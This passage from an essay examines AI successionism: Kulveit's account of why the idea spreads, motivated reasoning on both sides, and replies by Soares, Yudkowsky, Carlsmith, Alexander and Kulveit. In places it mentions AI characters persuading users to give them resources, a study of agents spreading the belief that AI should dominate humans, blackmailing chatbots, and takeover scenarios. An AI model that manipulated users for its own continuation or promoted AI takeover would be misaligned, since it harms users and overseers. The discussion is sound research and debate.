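Doubt about human values is only the first of these, and a successionist doesn't need it. Verdon's appeal to physics, for example, relies mainly on the third. So even if Kulveit is right that successionism comforts people, many of them may not have needed a low opinion of humanity to accept it.

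Kulveit predicts that the pressure will grow as very advanced AI gets closer and will be strongest among people with the closest social ties to its developers. He doesn't expect most of them to become successionists. They can also tell themselves that the risk is small, that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, or that they need to be near the work to make it safer.

The best-known successionists fit this prediction only loosely. Moravec and Sutton spent their careers trying to make machines more intelligent, but Faggella is a market researcher, Davis is a magazine editor and Shiller is a philosopher. People who publish their views are also a poor sample of those who hold them. Surveying engineers before and after they join AI companies would help show whether the job changes their minds, as Kulveit would expect, or whether the companies attract people who already like the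 idea of replacement.

### Builders and people who have lost hope

Suppose Marta trains models for an AI company and thinks there is a 10% chance that work like hers will kill everyone. She could resign, but she likes her colleagues and her salary. She could persuade herself that the risk is only 1%, or that a more reckless company would do the same work if she didn't. Or she could adopt successionism and decide that replacement by AI wouldn't be so bad. That view would horrify many of her friends, so she will probably try the other excuses first. If she is typical, successionism should spread among AI developers mainly when the easier excuses stop convincing them, for example because their models keep doing alarming things.

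One reader thought Kulveit was wrong to assume that successionists feel this tension. In the reader's view, most of them expect technology to turn out well and never seriously consider the downsides, so they have no fear or sadness to relieve. That seems plausible for a cheerful accelerationist like Tom, but less plausible for people who say the risk is high and keep building.

Someone who has lost hope has a different reason to change her mind. She expects to lose something whatever she does, and losing it will hurt less if she decides it wasn't worth much. A reader of the post compared this with how people cope with death. Some call it inevitable and get on with their lives, others avoid the subject, and others decide that it gives life meaning. The reader thought all three were comforting distortions, and that the first was the most likely response to AI. Another reader objected that accepting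 death is not a distortion, because people do die. This is a good objection about death, but a takeover is much less certain, so treating it as inevitable needs more justification.

Resignation alone isn't sour grapes, because a resigned person may still want what they think they can't have. The resigned employee whom Teslo met still didn't want humanity to lose control. Elon Musk is a better candidate, because in his bootloader posts he seems at first to hope that humanity will avoid replacement and later to accept it. If someone found a reliable way to keep humans in charge and Musk returned to his earlier hope, that would suggest he had accepted replacement only because he thought he couldn't prevent it.

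### Whether AI systems spread the idea

Kulveit adds that AI systems can pass on successionist ideas themselves. A chatbot character that says it is conscious, or makes users feel protective, may persuade them to keep it running and share it with others. Because companies train their models to sound harmless, he expects AI systems to promote milder ideas, such as partnership with humans or rights for AI, more often than outright replacement. He says some characters played by ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

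In a companion post, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit explains why such ideas could become more dangerous. In 1856 many Xhosa people in southern Africa came to believe that if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to hold the belief today, and Kulveit thinks this is because an idea that destroys its believers loses the people who would spread it. An idea that spread mainly among AIs wouldn't have that limit, so it could last even if it was disastrous for humans.

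A reader replied that most of the world's ideas already spread without help from the Xhosa, yet there are more than nine million Xhosa people. This shows that ideas don't become hostile to people merely because they can spread without their help. But it doesn't remove Kulveit's worry, since an idea could do a lot of harm by accident if nothing stopped it from spreading.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread from one AI agent to another. They had six agents work on a programming project and instructed one to promote a belief. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Milder beliefs, including one in favour of AI welfare, spread more widely. In longer chains of agents, the message often changed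 as each agent reworded it.

This supports the claim that AIs can pass such ideas to one another, but the researchers had first used another AI to rewrite the instructions repeatedly and keep the versions that spread best. In the chains, a short warning about ideas of this kind nearly stopped them from spreading. When Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. They also didn't test whether the agents could convince people, which Kulveit would need to show to explain why humans become successionists.

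### What a motive can and can't show

Having a motive to believe that AI should replace humanity doesn't make the belief false. A woman who has just bought a house by a river wants to believe that it won't flood, but she may still be right, and she can check the flood maps to find out.

A motive to accept replacement makes the believer's opinion less useful as evidence. Suppose an engineer with nothing at stake would accept the case for replacement 60% of the time if it were sound and 20% of the time if it weren't. A listener who starts at 50% should move to 75% on hearing that this engineer accepts it. Now suppose the engineer builds AI and wants to feel good about it, so he would accept the case 80% of the time if it were sound and 70% of the time if it weren't. The listener should then move only to about 53%. The engineer's agreement is now very weak evidence for replacement, but it isn't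 evidence against it.

The researcher Richard Ngo made a related objection to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. He would have preferred three posts: a neutral one about how ideas spread, one arguing against successionism, and one about why successionism in particular spreads. Kulveit replied that readers find the general theory confusing without an example, but accepted that he could have used several. He also said he had similar concerns about the belief that AI will bring doom.

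Another reader pointed out that most people who have thought carefully about the future probably reach their views at least partly by reasoning about it. Kulveit answered that ethics and predictions about the distant future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described, and that people with some competence in philosophy see clear mistakes in them. He may be right about those forms, though Shiller shows that a philosopher can defend replacement with some care. But this reply depends on the arguments being bad, a question his post had set aside. His point about profound-sounding reasons also applies to arguments for keeping humans in charge.

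People who fear AI also have motives for their beliefs. The same reader mentioned Tyler Cowen's suggestion that worrying about AI appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret insight into something enormously important. Another person wondered whether being almost certain of doom might be the comfortable belief, since further bad news would hardly hurt and people couldn't blame themselves for failing to prevent something almost inevitable. Safety researchers also have salaries and friends to consider. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's loyalties affect their reasoning, warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that people may notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

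### Attachment to things as they are

Successionists can tell this kind of story about anyone who wants humans to stay in charge. Humans are used to ruling, and they would probably be attached to their own species whether or not it deserved to rule. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias", and describes a survey of Californian electricity customers who could choose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable electricity, 60.2% preferred the combination they already had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the first group's.

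Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, they would ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she says both would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is best. They had in mind people who oppose making humans more intelligent but wouldn't want to make them less intelligent either.

The same question applies to how much authority AI systems have. Suppose Ruth wants AI to make neither more nor fewer government decisions than it does now. She may just be used to the present arrangement. To check, she could imagine that a disease makes officials slightly worse at their jobs, that governments let AI make some extra decisions to compensate, and that the disease later disappears. If Ruth would let AI keep its new powers, she should explain why she objects to granting them today. If she would take them away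 because she wants people she can vote out to make those decisions, she has a reason other than habit. This adapts a second test that Bostrom and Ord describe, in which people take a treatment to offset a poison and must decide what to do when the poison goes away.

The reversal test is much weaker against people who oppose replacing humanity. Bostrom and Ord accept that someone can prefer the status quo because a change would be costly or risky, or because it would be bad for people who already exist. Replacement could kill everyone alive, and nobody could undo it. In a footnote, they say that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think, and that they overlooked one way of answering it. So the test can identify people who dislike every new use of AI out of habit, but it doesn't show that wanting humanity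 to survive is a bias.

A preference for the new can also be biased. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of favouring change for its own sake. Someone who has grown fond of a future because she expects it is no more objective than someone who likes the present because she is used to it.

### How to recognize a rationalization

Since both sides have motives, it is more useful to look at how a particular person came to hold a belief and how she treats evidence about it. Three signs should make her, or anyone listening to her, suspicious:

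1. She adopted the belief after she took the job, or after she lost hope.
2. She holds it just as firmly after losing the reasons she gave for it.
3. She judges humans by one standard and AIs by another.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A person may learn something important at work, or find a better reason to replace the one she lost. She may also have evidence that humans and AIs differ. It would help if she wrote down in advance what would change her mind. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

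Matthew Barnett is a useful test case because he has come close to making the parity claim and has a motive to believe it, having co-founded the AI company Mechanize in 2025. But he published his doubts about the value of alignment in 2023 and 2024, so he can't have invented them to justify that job. He may have had other motives all along, including his hope that AI will help people live longer.

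His standards are harder to assess. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), he and his co-founders argue that AI isn't alien, because chatbots that cheat or blackmail people are behaving badly in human ways, and most chatbots rarely do such things. Yet in 2023 Barnett had treated ordinary human selfishness as a reason to doubt that obedient AI would do much good. Counting human flaws against humans while finding them reassuring in machines would be a double standard, but he thinks unaligned AIs and humans have comparable moral value, so he rates both fairly low. As for his reasons, much of his moral case depends on AIs probably being conscious. If strong evidence emerged that they weren't and he kept the same conclusion, that would be a sign of rationalization.

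Eliezer Yudkowsky passes the test of timing more clearly. He wanted to build superintelligence as a teenager and came to fear it only later, so the fear began as an unwelcome conclusion. His treatment of evidence is more open to criticism. Barnett and colleagues complain that he and Nate Soares never predicted that language models would be so easy to make friendly, yet now say their theory was always compatible with this. One person replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite misbehaving chatbots as support for their theory while treating friendly ones as weak evidence against it, much like the people Carlsmith criticized for their reactions to Sydney. Some of this difference is fair, since misbehaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour when a model has been trained to be friendly.

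Barnett and his colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of a double standard, because they seem to favour making humans more intelligent but oppose building superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky can answer that a cleverer human would still start with human values, while an AI probably wouldn't. That is a real difference, but Carlsmith's challenge about differences between people's values would apply to enhanced humans too.

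## How have safety researchers answered?

Showing that people have a motive to accept replacement by AI doesn't answer their arguments. Safety researchers have also tried to answer the arguments, at different steps between doubting human values and neglecting takeover. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reject the parity claim because they expect a misaligned AI to create nothing worth having. Joe Carlsmith leaves much of the doubt unchallenged but denies that it would make a takeover acceptable. Jan Kulveit defends humans more directly.

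### Caring about everyone is a human habit

Soares wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) partly because people kept assuming he thought only biological minds matter. He says he would count a future full of strange artificial minds as a win if they were having fun, even fun he couldn't understand. But he expects AI to leave the universe desolate, with no fun in it.

He distinguishes between two kinds of human desire. The first is personal taste, such as his preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate, and he doesn't care whether an AI shares it. The second, which he calls cosmopolitan, includes wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and wanting aliens to get whatever satisfies them. He thinks his critics assume that any intelligent mind will come to care about everyone, but they understand him to be demanding that AI share his personal tastes.

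In one of his parables, human explorers meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who wants to kill them and use their resources. The queen is sentient, so the humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing".

Another parable is aimed at people who are reassured that an AI's goals will probably be complicated. In it, an AI escapes, burns every human and alien child for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which no two puppets speak the same lines. The shows are extremely complex but completely worthless. Nobody watches them, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart.

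Yudkowsky and Soares answer Richard Sutton and Larry Page in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they would hate a future locked into the values of the 21st century. But they argue that people who want a universe with many kinds of civilization can't give control of it to a mind that would stop all the others from existing. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". They also think that not building superintelligence for the foreseeable future would be best both for people alive now and for the chance of a wonderful future, so no one has to choose between the two.

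This is a good answer to Beatriz, the successionist, because it appeals to her own wish for a worthy successor. If Soares is right about what AI would do, she should fear a takeover as much as he does.

A safety researcher could reply that someone who is complacent about AI takeover is wrong about AI. In Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an accelerationist gives humanity a 30% chance of being superseded by superintelligence and is fine with that. He and Liron Shapira disagree partly about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is false, a sufficiently clever AI might work out what matters and want it. But cruel people are often clever, so intelligence doesn't seem to guarantee kindness, at least in humans.

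In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Paul Christiano objected that Soares wasn't engaging with what Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson believe. As Christiano summarizes their position, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would prefer to get their own way. But humans shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for this or keep AIs as slaves forever, since they wouldn't want AIs to do the same if the positions were reversed. On this view, people today have also benefited from their ancestors' willingness to let values change, and it is unrealistic to expect AI to make the universe sterile.

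The point about slavery is persuasive, but it concerns how to treat AIs that already exist. It is not a reason to create AIs that want different things and then let them take over.

Christiano agreed with Soares that AIs won't have cosmopolitan values by default. He disagreed about whether an AI that had taken over would keep humans alive, and put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He argued that humans care slightly about weaker creatures, and that an AI that cared even a trillionth as much about us as about its other goals might leave us a small corner of the universe. Soares answered that powerful beings can ruin weaker ones by granting their wishes, much as teenagers might ruin themselves if they could commit permanently to a silly philosophy. Christiano thought that most people who saw their help was unwelcome would try something else. Another commenter asked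 why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. None of them could be confident, because they had only one species to learn from. Even if Christiano is right, leaving humans a corner of the universe wouldn't make the rest of it valuable.

A writer for Mindplex, in *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, accepts that an AI might destroy the Earth. He thinks of our successors as his grandchildren, and says he will still go out tomorrow even though a random shooter might kill him. But going out mostly risks his own life, while a company that builds a dangerous AI risks everyone's.

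Other critics think Soares and Yudkowsky are too fond of the idea of successors to humanity. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of wanting a posthuman species to usurp humanity and of hiding this from readers of their book. They say openly on the website that they want to build superintelligence eventually, and they describe humans or their descendants living alongside new civilizations rather than being replaced by them. This answer offers little reassurance to anyone who wants people to stay roughly as they are.

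### Neighbours who like paperclips

"Being nicer than Clippy", part of Carlsmith's 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, is a sequel to the essay about the deeper atheist. Clippy is the paperclip maximizer, and Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian with unlimited power could be just as deadly. People killed to make room for something else would hardly care whether it was paperclips or bliss.

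He therefore separates two fears that people usually treat as one. The first is that AI will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The second is that AI will decide what happens to the galaxies and waste them.

To show the difference, he imagines a group of friendly, law-abiding humans who are odd only in that they spend their money on paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their garages. Their neighbours listen to noise music or collect stamps, and a liberal society tolerates them all. He then supposes that the paperclip lovers are unusually clever and hard-working, and become the most powerful group on Earth without cheating anybody. They leave everyone else a large, safe backyard, but turn most of the universe into paperclips.

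Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to being invaded. Some violence that is justified against an invader would not be justified against a competitor.

This is another reason to think that parity wouldn't excuse a violent takeover. It also makes the deeper atheist's distrust less alarming, because people can live together even if each would build a different universe.

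Carlsmith wants humans to show the same restraint. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what living people would want if they were wiser and better informed, to the extent that their wishes agreed. He thought the programmers should consult all of humanity, not just themselves, for reasons such as fairness and "not being a jerk". Carlsmith thinks those reasons may also apply to any AIs with moral standing that already share the world with us. If having different values from ours were a reason to exclude them, it would be a reason to exclude many humans too. He doesn't extend this tolerance to murderers, slave owners or sadists of any kind.

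In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be objectionable and unwise. He thinks other powerful beings with their own norms may exist in the cosmos, and that a superintelligence should be a good citizen among them.

Sharing power could also make people safer. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of seizing everything, which it values at 100, and gets nothing if it fails. It should prefer any guaranteed share worth more than 20, but if its chance of success rises to 95%, it should refuse anything below 95. Carlsmith hopes that humans and AIs will be evenly enough matched, at some important stages, for such bargains to work. Both sides would also have to trust each other to keep the bargain.

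Beatriz could accept everything Carlsmith says about violence and still ask why AIs shouldn't inherit the universe peacefully, as the paperclip lovers do. Carlsmith doesn't have a complete answer. He admits that a future could respect property and democratic laws yet contain no love, joy or consciousness, so people who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. A strict utilitarian could also reject his boundaries altogether. She would cross them to create a much happier universe, but would then have to explain why anyone should trust her with power.

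### Alexander's conditions for a successor

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who went on to defend handover in 2026, described what he would want from a successor. He could imagine siding with either Page or Musk, depending on the AI. In his optimistic story, robots with recognizable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious cloud of tiny machines turns everything into paperclips. He expects something in between.

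He would want a successor to be conscious, preferably as many separate individuals, and would like it to care about art and philosophy. A paperclip maximizer would study physics because that helps it make paperclips, but it would have no use for music. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and training an AI ruthlessly for one goal might prevent such accidents.

Alexander doubts that people can avoid the problem by merging with machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

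Like Cowen and Williams, he imagines aliens who want us gone, and he bets that even Page would want to stop them. He doesn't think stopping them would be speciesist, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to object to colonists wiping them out. He appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force.

Beatriz might say that some of these conditions are only human tastes, since a blissful hive mind with no interest in music could still have a wonderful existence. Her objection is fair against treating music as essential but weaker against requiring consciousness, because an unconscious hive mind couldn't enjoy anything.

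If she accepts the conditions, she needs alignment research as much as the utilitarians who want blissful AIs do. Alexander doesn't think a successor like this will appear by default. He says making a successor to be proud of would take the same kind of work as making one people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

### Kulveit's case for humanity

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit calls for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies". He warns against two popular defences of humanity. The first, that AI will never be very capable, will look foolish as AI improves. The second, that no AI could matter morally, is philosophically weak, and its defenders will have to argue with AIs that speak up for themselves.

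He begins his own defence by arguing that individual people could be much wiser and cleverer than they are now, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. He thinks we should improve ourselves first. If a wiser humanity then chose to hand over power, that would be very different from losing it through competition between companies and countries.

This is a useful reply to critics like Barnett, who judge humans by how they spend their money today. But one reader answered that AI is improving far faster than human biology, and that there are still many wars 80 years after the United Nations was founded. Another thought humans would probably destroy themselves even without AI, in which case building it would at least leave something intelligent in the solar system. That argument assumes that humans are very likely to destroy themselves and that the AI left behind would be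 worth having. Soares would deny the second assumption.

A third reader complained that Kulveit had conceded too much. Even if people were already as clever as they could ever be, the reader argued, most wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered. This seems true, and it suggests that unused potential isn't the main reason people want humanity to last. Bernard Williams's appeal to loyalty comes closer to explaining why they do.

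Kulveit also argues that replacement would be illegitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. And since nobody fully understands consciousness or value, replacing humanity might destroy something precious that we can't yet describe.

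The point about force and trickery is the strongest of these arguments. The appeal to ancestors is weaker, because many of them would also have opposed letting women vote. Beatriz could reply that Shiller's plan, in which people choose to have fewer children, needs neither force nor trickery. But nearly everyone would have to choose this, and Kulveit is surely right that most people wouldn't.

Barnett raises a different challenge in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future AIs will quite likely be moral patients, so anyone who wants to treat them as property needs a specific ethical reason beyond the fact that they aren't human. Kulveit's argument about legitimacy can still hold if Barnett is right, just as a family can refuse to give its house to a stranger without claiming that the stranger has no rights.

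### Should researchers keep their doubts to themselves?

If doubts about humanity can make people complacent, perhaps researchers shouldn't publish them. Kulveit partly supports this worry, though he doesn't call for silence. He thinks most people can't tell sophisticated philosophy from sophisticated nonsense. Some readers of a careful essay about human selfishness might therefore remember only the selfishness.

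An invented example shows how publication could do harm even if the essay were right. Suppose 100 people each do ten hours of safety work a week, and the essay gives them good reason to move one of those hours to preventing human coups. Ninety do so, but the other ten become discouraged and stop work altogether. If an hour on coups is worth 10% more than the hour it replaces, publication adds the equivalent of nine hours a week and loses 100. If an hour on coups is worth three times as much, publication adds the equivalent of 180 hours, which outweighs the loss. So the case for caution is strongest when the doubt is justified but makes little difference to what people should do.

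Nobody has measured how many readers become discouraged, and silence has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Successionists have been publishing since at least 1988. If safety researchers avoided the subject, curious people would find Moravec and Sutton without finding Christiano's warning about the automated PepsiCo. Researchers also need to discuss human failings to decide who should control AI and what values it should have. A group that refused to consider that its own government might misuse a superintelligence could easily help build one for a tyrant.

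Silence would also damage trust. If safety researchers published only conclusions that favoured humanity, outsiders would have no more reason to believe them than to believe an engineer who needs to feel good about building AI. And if someone leaked the researchers' private doubts, those doubts would seem more convincing than they should.

Commenters on Soares's essay had a similar argument, about confident predictions of doom rather than doubts about humans. One was annoyed that people in his own movement kept making claims he strongly disagreed with. He felt that integrity required him to disown them publicly, but he thought this would be bad for everyone and wanted a compromise. Another replied that he should just say where he disagreed, because allies should share principles, not conclusions. That is also good advice for people who doubt human values. They can write that humans are often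 cruel and, on the same page, that this is no reason to trust a misaligned AI.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has done something like this. In the interview that Qureshi and Wiblin summarize, he examines arguments that human extinction might be morally desirable, but concludes that we should stay committed to humanity's survival. A listener might still remember only the arguments for extinction, but she would have heard an answer to them from someone who took them seriously.

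Researchers should probably publish their doubts about human values. They should make clear which humans and which AIs they are comparing, and what they think people should do as a result. A new, untested doubt can wait until a few critics have read it.

### Arguments as weapons

Richard Ngo worried about the opposite kind of speech, in which safety researchers attack successionism as an ideology. He suggested that Kulveit's post could be seen as a new weapon in a contest between movements. Each side already explained away the other's beliefs, for example by calling people who fear AI neurotic, but Kulveit's account of how successionism spreads was much more sophisticated. Ngo had made a similar mistake when he introduced a general idea about power through a criticism of "wokeness". He later hesitated to share that post because readers with different politics would probably reject it.

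Kulveit partly confirms the danger in his reply. His impression is that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, the similar post about AI safety that Ngo imagined would weaken concern about AI whether or not AI is dangerous.

One reader compressed Kulveit's points into slogans, such as "Humans really do matter" and "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", then remembered Ngo's objection and felt bad about making ammunition. Someone else saw nothing to regret, arguing that humanity must win to survive and needs ammunition to win. A third person warned that catchy phrases can polarize people, and that institutions that quietly keep everyone safe, such as those that protect the food supply, may do more good.

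Loyalty to humans can also turn into loyalty to only some of them. Another commenter said white nationalists would probably oppose replacement by AI, since they want their own group to survive. Others answered that ethnic hatred would make it harder for people to cooperate on measures such as pausing AI.

Ngo's concern doesn't justify ignoring successionism. As one of Kulveit's defenders said, people in the AI industry who want to replace humanity are a danger to it, and others need to understand how they came to that view. But a theory about opponents' motives should make falsifiable predictions, and its proponents should also answer those opponents' arguments. Shapira recorded his debate with the accelerationist in the weeks after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, an attack that both men condemned. They traced their disagreement to the orthogonality thesis and to how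 capable a superintelligence would be, and researchers can at least look for evidence about both.
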